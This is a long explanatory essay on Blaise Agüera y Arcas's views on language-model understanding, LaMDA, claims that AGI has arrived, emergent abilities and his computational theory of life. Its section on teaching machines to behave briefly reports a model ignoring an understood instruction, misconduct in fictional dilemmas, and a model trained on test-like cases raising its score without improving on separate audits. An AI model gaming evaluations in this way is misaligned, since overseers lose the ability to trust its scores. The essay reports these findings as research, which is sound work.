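# Blaise Agüera y Arcas on artificial general intelligence and existential risk

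## Blaise Agüera y Arcas and his case that language models understand

Blaise Agüera y Arcas (born 1975) is an American AI researcher, software engineer and author, and a vice president and Fellow at Google. He studied physics at Princeton and in 2003 founded the company that became Seadragon Software, whose technology let people zoom smoothly through very large images. Microsoft bought the company in 2006 and used its technology in Photosynth, a program that assembled ordinary photographs of a place into a three-dimensional model. He became the architect of Bing Maps and left for Google in 2013.

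His team at Google built machine learning that runs on the phone itself, for tasks such as face unlocking and speech recognition. They also invented federated learning, in which each phone downloads a shared model, trains it a little on the data it holds, and sends back only the resulting changes to the model's numbers, so users' data never leave their devices. A server averages the changes from many phones to improve the model, then sends it out again. In 2016 he founded Artists and Machine Intelligence, a Google programme that pairs artists with engineers. He now leads Paradigms of Intelligence, a Google group that does basic research on AI and artificial life. He has also co-written critiques of algorithms that supposedly read character from faces.

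Agüera y Arcas thinks that large language models understand what people tell them, and in 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that artificial general intelligence already exists. Yet he considers human extinction by a rogue superintelligence too unlikely to be a global priority. This combination of views is unusual, since most people who dismiss that risk do so because they doubt that AI is intelligent.

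A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then converse, write and carry out tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is competent across a wide range of tasks, including ones outside its training, though people disagree about where the threshold lies. Superintelligence would be better than humans at almost any cognitive task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparable, irreversible loss of humanity's future.

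### The LaMDA essay

In 2015 his team was working on next-word prediction for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, and neither he nor anyone he knew expected that work to lead to general intelligence. He told MIT's Poggio Lab in a 2026 interview that a series of conversations in 2021 with LaMDA, a Google chatbot, changed his mind. LaMDA was crude by today's standards, but it could write a short working function that appeared nowhere in its training data. It could also perform a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no further training, an ability called in-context learning.

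He published a long essay about these conversations online in December 2021, and the journal *Daedalus* printed a shorter version the following spring. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022) responds to the complaint that machine learning is "just statistics" by arguing that statistics do amount to understanding, "in any falsifiable sense".

Agüera y Arcas starts with how Google made LaMDA. Engineers trained it on a huge archive of web text, then adjusted it with a few thousand turns of dialogue that human raters had marked for being sensible and specific. By those criteria, "I don't know" is a bad answer to a question about one's favourite island, because it is sensible but vague. LaMDA named Crete. It has never been anywhere, and he says it was bullshitting, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speaking with indifference to the truth. When he asked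 whether it preferred "Lambda Island", it stuck with Crete and mentioned the palace of Knossos. This consistency interests him more than the invention, because to stay consistent with a partner, a speaker has to keep track of what the partner has heard and will expect. That means modelling the partner, the partner's model of the speaker, and so on. Psychologists call this capacity theory of mind.

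In his best example, he told LaMDA a story in which Alice comes into a room to read, puts her glasses in the drawer of a coffee table, and leaves without them. Bob then sneaks in without her knowledge and moves the glasses under a sofa cushion. Asked where Alice would look first when she returned, LaMDA answered that she would look in the drawer, and added that Bob had hidden the glasses under the cushion. A correct answer requires distinguishing where the glasses are from where Alice believes they are. Developmental psychologists give small children much the same puzzle, and most fail it until they are about four.

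One success proves little, because similar stories are common in text and he chose the transcript himself, though he warns readers that other replies were off-target or nonsensical. In 2023 the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such a story could make a model fail. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, correctly predicted that a person who read the misleading "chocolate" label on a bag of popcorn would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, the model gave the same answer.

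Agüera y Arcas argues that behaviour should settle whether a language model understands. Teachers find out whether pupils understand a concept by testing them, and researchers test models in the same way. A critic who grants that a model passes every test but still denies that it understands is making a claim that no observation could disprove. Understanding also comes in degrees, from superficial to nuanced and from abstract to embodied, and nobody has said how to tell real understanding from fake at any level. Until somebody does, he would drop the notion of "fake understanding".

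He thinks, however, that no test for personhood exists. He opened one of his first conversations with LaMDA by asking whether it was a philosophical zombie, a hypothetical being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience. LaMDA denied it, and when he asked how he would know, it replied that he would have to take its word and that he could not prove he wasn't one either. He concedes that the exchange proves nothing, but argues that people also learn about one another's inner states only by interacting. Alan Turing had already remarked that the one sure way to know whether a machine thinks is to be the machine. Agüera y Arcas concludes that there is no objective answer to when an "it" becomes a "who". People will decide through the relationships they form, and he expected many of them to regard language models as a "who" very soon. He added that none of this obliges anyone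 to give the models rights, or even the care that people give a dog or a cat.

### The Lemoine affair

On 9 June 2022 *The Economist* ran his essay under the headline *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness*. It opens with another LaMDA transcript, set in a kindergarten playground. Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion, with a quick glance at Ramesh. Mateo squashes it in his fist, and Ramesh looks grimly satisfied. Agüera y Arcas asked LaMDA why Ramesh might be pleased if Ramesh had tried to play with Lucy earlier. LaMDA suggested that Ramesh might think Lucy was learning that Mateo may not always be a good playmate.

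He sketches a theory based on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's idea that human brains grew through competition to model other people, the most complicated things around. He argues that a network that learns to predict human dialogue must model people too. On this view, consciousness is the word for what it is like to model oneself in the same way.

Within days, *The Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed LaMDA was sentient. Prater (2022), in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, writes that Lemoine had taken his evidence to the company, where Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, Google's head of responsible innovation, rejected it. Lemoine went public, and Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. A spokesperson said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient, "and lots of evidence against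 it".

His two positions are compatible, though the timing looked awkward because he had just written of feeling the ground shift under his feet. A system can make strides towards consciousness without being conscious. More importantly, he had argued in *Daedalus* that language models show for the first time how understanding can be separate from the emotions and bodily life that humans share with other animals. He also gave no weight to the model's statements about itself. Lemoine's transcript, which Mind Matters (2022) reprinted in part, includes LaMDA's statement that it is "in fact, a person". Agüera y Arcas had received much the same assurance when he asked about zombies, and had set it aside because Google had trained the system to give specific and plausible answers whether or not they had any basis.

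The company's "lots of evidence against" does not fit so well, because if nobody can test for feelings, evidence against them is as hard to find as evidence for them. Three months later, when a questioner at a lecture asked him about emotion in such models, he was more careful. He thought they do not feel, but he said the question was impossible to ask rigorously. Part of his reason for answering no was that a language model has no dopamine or serotonin, which is an odd argument from someone who holds that minds do not depend on their materials.

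### From "no" to "in this account, yes"

By August 2025 Agüera y Arcas had a different answer. *Life, Intelligence, and Consciousness*, his essay for the Long Now Foundation, defends functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. He distinguishes two meanings of "consciousness". The first is simple awareness of the environment and of one's own condition, which he says even bacteria have in rudimentary form. The second is self-consciousness, or awareness of one's own awareness. He follows the neuroscientist Michael Graziano in tracing self-consciousness to social life, where a creature that models other minds, which are also modelling it, ends up with a model of itself.

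He then asks whether modern AI models are conscious and replies, "In this account, yes." He argues that a helpful assistant cannot do its job without modeling the user, a self that suits its role, and the user's picture of that self.

Some philosophers imagine a silicon system that behaves like a person but feels nothing. Agüera y Arcas responds by comparing it to an animal that walks through a forest and eats only the fruit. Nobody calls the animal a "fruit zombie" that picks fruit without recognising it, because recognising fruit just is the ability to pick it out. He says consciousness is likewise the ability to deal with other minds that have a view of one's own mind. The comparison works for fruit because nobody thinks anything is left to explain once the picking has been explained, but philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of consciousness. His "yes" follows from his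 definition, so a reader who rejects the definition learns nothing new about chatbots. He partly concedes this when he allows that no explanation may satisfy everyone.

He is also less emphatic when he writes with others. A month later, *Consciousness Across Three Worldviews*, which he wrote with Sarvapriyananda and Rovelli, described the scientific view as being that consciousness is what it is like to have a self-model, and applied this to large-brained animals and "perhaps to sophisticated-enough AIs". In *What is Intelligence?*, published the same month, Agüera y Arcas (2025) presses the point about method, arguing that anyone who says a thing passes every test for a property yet lacks it is relying on faith rather than science. Other experts' views vary widely. In 2023 David Chalmers, who did most to make the philosophical zombie famous, put the chance of conscious AI within a decade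 at about 25%, according to *AI and Consciousness*.

On how people should treat these systems, he suggested in 2022 that relationships may come to matter more than the unanswerable question of whether the feelings are real, since people have always cared for others who cannot care for them in return. In the 2025 essays he does not derive any duties from his "yes", and he would need more argument to do so. He explains redness, sweetness and hunger as patterns that matter to the wellbeing of a living body, and a chatbot has no metabolism to maintain. A system might have the kind of self-model he describes even though nothing can go well or badly for it, and on most ethical views a being has a claim on others because things can go well or badly for it.

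### Bender and Marcus

Many researchers would dispute his claim that the models understand, even before the question of consciousness arose. In a 2022 survey of language technology specialists by Julian Michael and colleagues, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa said there was still "definitely no consensus" on what understanding would mean.

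The most systematic objection comes from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who set it out with Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained on text alone receives only the forms, and that more text does not supply what the forms relate to.

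They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. It has never seen land, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The small talk goes well. Then the other castaway reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot send a useful answer. Its earlier replies seemed to make sense because the castaway was supplying the meaning herself. Bender made the same point during the Lemoine affair, when she said that people have built machines that produce words mindlessly but have not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind them.

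That diagnosis is awkward for anyone who judges understanding by conversation, and the LaMDA essay contains some support for it. Agüera y Arcas quotes Graziano on ventriloquists, whose audience cannot help perceiving a mind in the puppet. He replies that the relation with LaMDA runs both ways because, unlike a puppet, the model builds a picture of the person it is talking to.

He has several replies on meaning itself. One is that a brain never touches a coffee table either. It receives sights and sounds as patterns of neural activity and has to find how those patterns go together. Another is that text carries a good deal of information about the physical world. He told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and "it" broke, and LaMDA took "it" to be the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA took "it" to be the violin. Grammar cannot decide either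 case, and he says no web page described these accidents before he did. LaMDA had solved a small version of the bear problem.

He also cites Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf and wrote vividly about colours that she knew only through language. Her example supports his case less than he thinks, because she also had touch, smell and a teacher. It shows that language can extend a mind that already has experience of the world, but not that language can create a mind from nothing. Bender and Koller's argument, however, covers only systems that learn from form alone, and developers now train the leading models on images and sound as well, as he predicted.

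Researchers have since looked inside trained networks. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, its predictions changed to match. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did something similar with a real language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered Sacramento. So training on form can produce structured models of the things that the form is about. This still falls short of meaning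 on Bender's definition, since an Othello board is nobody's communicative intent, but it suggests that the octopus could know a good deal more about the world than it first seemed.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its outputs was full of impossible roads, and its performance fell when they forced detours. This gives a working distinction between sound and hollow competence, of the kind Agüera y Arcas said nobody had. He can answer that the detours exposed the flaw, so behaviour is still the test, but a behavioural test reveals this flaw only if the examiner thinks of detours. When the Poggio Lab interviewer suggested that models might run on a patchwork of local rules, he accepted that the real issue is how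 well their world models generalise, but insisted that anyone who denies they have any is "in denial".

In 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that the language these systems produce "doesn't actually mean anything at all" (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*). His evidence is the errors they make. In 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The model continued that the person drinks it and is now dead. Nobody who knew what juice is would write that, however tired or careless. A slight rewording may produce the right answer, but Marcus and Davis thought this made the problem worse, because a user can't tell in advance which wording will work, and so a fluent, correct answer to one question is no evidence that the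 model will get the next one right.

Agüera y Arcas calls this a double standard. He told Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?*, about a public debate with the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who had said that language models lack common sense. He asked her three or four common-sense questions and she got one wrong, but nobody concluded that she lacked common sense. He also complains that critics keep citing failures that newer models no longer make, or make only once in a hundred tries.

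Agüera y Arcas is right that the examples are ageing, and a list of old errors doesn't refute his case. But his reply is mostly about how many errors models make, while Marcus's complaint is about which questions they get wrong. People can roughly predict which questions a clever colleague will get wrong, but they often can't do this for a model. Agüera y Arcas himself calls the abilities of these systems jagged, with strengths and weaknesses that don't match human ones. That unevenness is compatible with some kind of understanding, and Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, call for a broader science of intelligence to resolve such questions. But the unevenness does mean that a good exam result justifies less trust in a model than in a person.

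### Telling a machine how to behave

If models understand language, people can tell them in words how to act. Agüera y Arcas bases his approach to AI ethics on this idea in *Can Machines Learn How to Behave?*, an essay he presented as a lecture in September 2022. Earlier writers on the subject used the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved, to warn that a machine with a crude numerical goal might harm its owners in the same way. *Alignment is proven tractable*, a 2026 forum post, claims that this obstacle is gone because computers can now understand both what people's words mean and what they actually want.

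His own example involves translating Turkish, whose pronouns do not mark gender. Google's translation software used to render the pronoun as "her" in a sentence about a nurse and "his" in one about a doctor. Engineers spent a great deal of time building special versions to correct this, and he found it disturbing that such a minor ethical problem should take so much work. With LaMDA, he simply gave an instruction to make no assumptions about the gender of any profession, followed by the sentence about the nurse. It wrote "her". When he pointed out the assumption, it responded with a question about how to avoid the mistake, and on the next try it produced "his/her". He admits that he ran the exchange several times before it went this well.

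He draws two recommendations from it. Developers should ask the model for the behaviour they want, and then hold it to account. Just as professions examine their candidates, developers should test models for ethical behaviour and not release any that cannot reliably pass. He would teach machines good conduct directly, without giving them hungers or a will to dominate that their ethics would have to struggle against.

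In the nurse example, LaMDA may well have understood the instruction by Agüera y Arcas's own behavioural standard, but it broke the instruction anyway. This differs from Midas's problem, which was getting his wish across, because a model can understand a wish perfectly and still not act on it.

Anthropic has since tried teaching ethics on a much larger scale to its language model, Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues report experiments on older versions of the model. Training Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misconduct in one set of fictional dilemmas. Training it on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about its constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants it to act and why. This approach is close to what Agüera y Arcas had in mind, and it improved Claude's behavior in situations quite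 unlike those in the training.

The same experiments raise a problem for his idea of an examination. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its results on separate audits did not. A medical licence is meaningful because candidates who pass have usually learned things they can use on the ward. A model can train for a test without learning anything that carries over, and an examiner could not tell from the score alone. In December 2026 Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That general judgement comes from people who study the insides of these models, and it carries more weight than one encouraging set of experiments on older models. Telling a model in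 words how to behave, and why, looks like the better way to teach it. The qualifying exam he wanted would have to consist largely of situations that nobody had used in the teaching.

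## The claim that artificial general intelligence is already here

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, that the best language models of the day, which they call frontier models, already had the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that ChatGPT, Bard and Claude invented court cases, repeated biases from their training data and got simple sums wrong. But in their view, a machine free of every such flaw, including the ones people share, would be a superintelligence, and building one is a separate project.

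They compare these models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. Its programmers could sequence instructions, repeat them in loops and make them depend on conditions, so it could do many kinds of calculation that earlier machines could not. Today's computers are far faster, more reliable and easier to use, yet people still recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The two authors expect people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way.

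The comparison is slightly too generous to the models. A general-purpose computer is general in an exact sense, because given enough time and memory it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. Later engineers mostly added speed, capacity and convenience. No equivalent theorem exists for intelligence, and more time would not necessarily correct a model that multiplies wrongly.

### Five kinds of generality

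Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five respects in which the models are general. They can discuss any topic that people have written about online. They do many tasks, from summarising to customer support. They handle several modalities, or kinds of input and output, such as text, images and sound. They converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between pairs that had no example translations in the training data. Finally, they are instructable, thanks to the in-context learning that had struck Agüera y Arcas in LaMDA.

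The argument depends mostly on in-context learning, because the other four kinds of breadth depend heavily on what developers put into training. An engineer building a narrow system has to choose a task, then collect and label data for it. Even a system trained on several tasks can do only those that somebody planned, whereas a language model can try anything a user can describe. Hardly any designer would have planned for one of their sample prompts, which defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", and asks for some.

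They see a real break here between narrow and general AI, but they also describe general intelligence as "a multidimensional scorecard", with no single yes-or-no answer. These ideas are in tension, because if generality consists of many scores, somebody has to decide how high the scores must be for a system to count as general. Much of the later dispute has been about where to set that threshold.

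### Why others would not agree

The essay gives four reasons why others are reluctant to accept that artificial general intelligence is already here: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans or living things are special, and worry about the economic consequences.

The authors share the first, and grant that passing a medical exam does not make a model a doctor. They also warn that people mistake fluency for intelligence. They name this error after Chauncey Gardiner, the hero of *Being There*, whom everyone takes seriously because he looks the part.

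The rival theories mainly hold that intelligence needs explicit symbols and logical rules. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig cite Noam Chomsky and Gary Marcus as examples of this view. They reply that programs built on this principle were always brittle, because words like "chair" and "red" have blurred edges and few inferences hold without exception. For example, a red chair can also be blue. They add that neural networks can learn symbolic representations for themselves and can in theory approximate any function a computer can compute. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't show that training on text will find the right network.

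They therefore distinguish two kinds of critic. A prescriptive critic holds that a system must pass the test and also work in a certain way inside. They reject this view because they think passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, people should improve the test. An empirical critic predicts that a certain way of building AI will fail. Such predictions can guide research, but a system built that way refutes them if it passes a well-made test. The authors say a critic who sees a model pass and then writes a harder test is doing useful work, though they advise waiting a few weeks before dismissing AI as hype again.

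They leave consciousness out of the definition, partly because nobody can test for it, but mainly because no discovery about it would change how well a system performs any task. This argument holds whether or not Agüera y Arcas is right in his later view that such models are conscious.

On economics, they suspect that people who call AI "neither artificial nor intelligent" are often expressing insecurity at a time when the gains go to the rich. They would rather directly debate who benefits from AI and who is harmed. They may be right about some critics' motives, but critics with a stake in the answer can still be correct.

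### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

One of their doubts about tests is mathematical and matters for safety. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities that small models lacked entirely and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), showed how a scoring rule can create such a jump.

Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. If errors in different digits are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^5.

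| Chance of getting each digit right (p) | Average digits right, out of five | Chance that the whole answer is right (p^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 59% |

The number of correct digits rises in even steps, while the chance of a perfect answer starts near zero and then climbs steeply. Marking only whole answers therefore makes a model seem to go suddenly from being unable to multiply to being able to. A short test exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.2, a model gets the whole answer right about once in 3,000 tries, so it will almost certainly score zero on a hundred questions.

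Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digit errors are not really independent, but models in the GPT-3 family behaved much as the formula predicts. Their arithmetic improved smoothly with size when the researchers gave partial credit, and even the small models beat chance on a larger set of questions. The researchers also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

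Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conclude that general intelligence is continuous, and that this casts doubt on fears of superintelligent abilities emerging suddenly. The evidence does not support so broad a conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that they have explained away only some of the reported emergent abilities, and that language models may still have such abilities. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the Anthropic researcher Alex Tamkin said that some jumps remain even under continuous measures. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), agrees. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear only once a model's error at predicting text falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains under continuous scoring.

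A jump in scores can matter even if it comes entirely from the scoring rule. Jason Wei, who had catalogued emergent abilities, told Quanta Magazine that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. Similarly, a five-step computer break-in fails if any step fails, so an attacker's success rate could go from 3% to 59% while each skill improved gradually. Evaluators could predict this by measuring the steps separately, but only if they had identified the steps beforehand.

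### The replies of 2023

A week after the essay, Marcus and Ernest Davis published a rebuttal, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). It disputes both the essay's factual claims and its definition of AGI.

The factual dispute is over Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that frontier models are competent at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", so long as people can pose the task in words and measure the result. Marcus and Davis thought this was obviously false. The models of 2023 could not reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, though their training data presumably included explanations of all three. Nor could they write a biography without making things up. Good exam results were hard to interpret because outsiders did not know how many law exams were in GPT-4's training data.

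Marcus had earlier consulted Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term AGI, about its definition. He settled on a flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. The models fell shortest on reliability. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is more optimistic about AI than Marcus and Davis, but they report that he also thought the essay had lowered the standard for AGI.

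They add that a thing can have many uses without being intelligent. Their example is graphics chips, which engineers designed for video games and now use to train neural networks. The analogy is weak because nobody can give a graphics chip a new job by describing it in English. They argue more convincingly that nobody can know that the most important parts of AGI exist until somebody has built the whole.

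Emily Bender, who denies that such models understand anything, read through the essay with the sociologist Alex Hanna on their podcast the same month. The notes to the DAIR Institute's *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) call the claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". The complaint about moving goalposts concerns the definition. But their reading list includes a paper they had co-written against treating any benchmark as a measure of general ability. That objection also concerns the facts, because without a valid test nobody has evidence that a machine is general. By 2025, Hanna and Bender were rejecting the concept itself in *The Myth of AGI*.

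*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind including Legg, accepts most of the facts but disputes the definition. It agrees that AGI depends on what a system can do and requires neither consciousness nor a body, and that generality is crucial. But it argues that the definition should also include a measure of performance, because breadth is not yet enough if a model can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct.

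Their scheme therefore grades a system on both the range of tasks it covers and how well it does them. An "Emerging AGI" is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person across most non-physical tasks. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and higher levels match the top 10% and the top 1%. Superintelligence outperforms everyone. In September 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging overall and Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level they thought closest to most earlier definitions of AGI.

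On this scheme, the models had crossed a threshold, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had applied the term AGI one level lower than most people would. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, so anyone who asks whether today's models are Competent must first decide both.

### The case made again in *Nature*

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary that AGI has arrived. Chen, a philosopher, told Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

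Their definition supplies what DeepMind's researchers had found missing, because it requires both breadth across many domains and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which they do not require because hardly any human makes them. They judge that frontier models have reached the first two tiers, and if that is right, the complaint about five-digit multiplication no longer applies.

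Philosophers who discussed the commentary under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* mostly criticised the definition. Tim Maudlin imagined a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible input. He argued that it would behave perfectly but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence cannot just be behaviour. In the *Noema* essay's terms, this is a prescriptive criticism, and a good one, because no improvement to the test would exclude the table. It shows less about real machines, which have to produce their answers some other way because such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin replied that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

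Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, but dismiss the requirement to control a body as human-centred. The 2023 essay mostly avoids this inconsistency by limiting its claim to information tasks and acknowledging that manual labour remained a major challenge for AI.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the argument is circular. Engineers optimise language models to produce the signs by which people recognise thought, so those signs cannot count as evidence of thought. This objection is persuasive about conversation but has less force for tasks whose results can be tested, and Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or does not.

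Milton Mueller rejects the concept of AGI outright. In the subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls it an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". If he is right, saying that AGI has not yet arrived is as confused as saying that it is already here. Regulators could do without the term and ask what a given system can do, and how reliably, but they would still have to deal with the fact that one system now does work that used to need many separate ones.

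### Two measurements

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in 23 lines of work including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The agents received the same briefs and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Some agents submitted corrupt files, or eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

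That result, which came two years after the essay, is hard to reconcile with competence at pretty much any information task. A defender could say that an architectural model is not something people ask for and receive in words, and the agents did better at writing reports and code for charts. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were also too early in calling models that could reliably run a small online business, from product design to marketing, "likely imminent".

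The scores then rose quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Part of the gain came from adding a second agent that played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

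The index is all-or-nothing, like the five-digit answer, because the client either accepts the work or rejects it. When Mazeika and colleagues had judges compare the agents with one another in 2025, newer models were already doing steadily better, even though nearly every project failed. The leap to 41.3% may therefore be the steep part of a smooth curve, but for clients it still turns the agents from a curiosity into usable contractors.

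The index leaves out teamwork and any project that involves dealing with the client, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do that share of remote jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. But few freelancers could produce acceptable work in even half of those 23 trades, and the best models probably exceed any single person in breadth.

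*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests reliability with 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the errors involved visual perception. The digit formula explains much of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four of four questions right only 89% of the time. Marcus's examples are out of date, but his objection still applies when someone needs every answer to be correct, because a small error rate on each question becomes a large one over many questions.

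The essay's claim about breadth has held up well. Marcus and Davis thought AGI was probably a few paradigm shifts away, yet the systems that now complete two-fifths of the freelance projects are still language models that take instructions, with added tools and critics. The essay's claim about competence was wrong at the time. People who call the models of late 2026 AGI can cite the quality of their work across many fields, whereas the case in 2023 depended on treating breadth as evidence of quality.

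## His theory of life and intelligence as computation, prediction and cooperation

When next-word prediction turned out to produce general abilities, Agüera y Arcas looked to biology for the reason, and he published his answer in two books in 2025. The short *What Is Life?* is also the opening chapter of the 600-page *What Is Intelligence?*. In both, he argues that living things are computers that reproduce themselves, become more complex by merging, and survive by predicting what will happen around them. He defines intelligence as this prediction, so he considers every living thing intelligent to some degree.

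### Life as computation

Around 1950, before anyone knew the structure of DNA, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself: a tape of instructions describing itself, a mechanism that reads the tape and builds what it describes, and a way to copy the tape for the offspring. In their April 2025 *Noema* essay, *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point out that a universal Turing machine has the same technical requirements. Alan Turing's imaginary device of 1936 can carry out any computation by reading and writing symbols on a tape.

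In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, an extract from the longer book, Agüera y Arcas insists that DNA is literally a program. The letters CGA cause a cell to add the amino acid arginine to the protein it is building. He grants that cells compute very differently from laptops. A human body has some 300 quintillion ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, all working at once while heat jostles their parts in every direction. But any computer can emulate any other, given enough time. When programmers first ran von Neumann's self-copying design in 1994, copying itself once took 63 billion time steps.

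He told Crockett that he defines life as a "self-modifying computational state of matter" that can grow, heal and pass on its form to copies of itself. The definition depends on function, whatever the material. He illustrates function by comparing a rock, which is still a rock when cut in half, with a kidney, which stops working. He argues that things with functions exist because whatever repairs or copies itself persists, while everything else decays.

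### An experiment with random code

This leaves the question of how the first replicator arose. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and seven colleagues tried to watch one arise. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired strings at random, joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes, ran it as a program and split it back into two. It also gave each byte a 0.024% chance of changing at random, which altered about 2,000 bytes per epoch. The researchers set no goal and gave no reward for copying.

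The strings run in BFF, a variant of a deliberately minimal programming language from 1993 called Brainfuck. A BFF program has two heads that move along the tape on which the program itself is written, so it can rewrite itself or its partner. Most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing. Five that do something are enough to make a replicator:

| Character | Effect |
|---|---|
| `[` | Opens a loop |
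| `{` | Moves the second head one place left |
| `.` | Copies the byte under the first head to the place under the second |
| `>` | Moves the first head one place right |
| `]` | Goes back to `[`, unless the byte under the first head is zero |

Suppose the first string in a pair begins with `[{.>]`. Both heads start at place 1. The second head moves left and wraps around to place 128, the end of the tape. The program copies byte 1 there and moves the first head to place 2. On the next pass, it copies byte 2 to place 127. After 64 passes, a mirror image of the first string has replaced the second. Further passes rewrite the same bytes until the run reaches its step limit.

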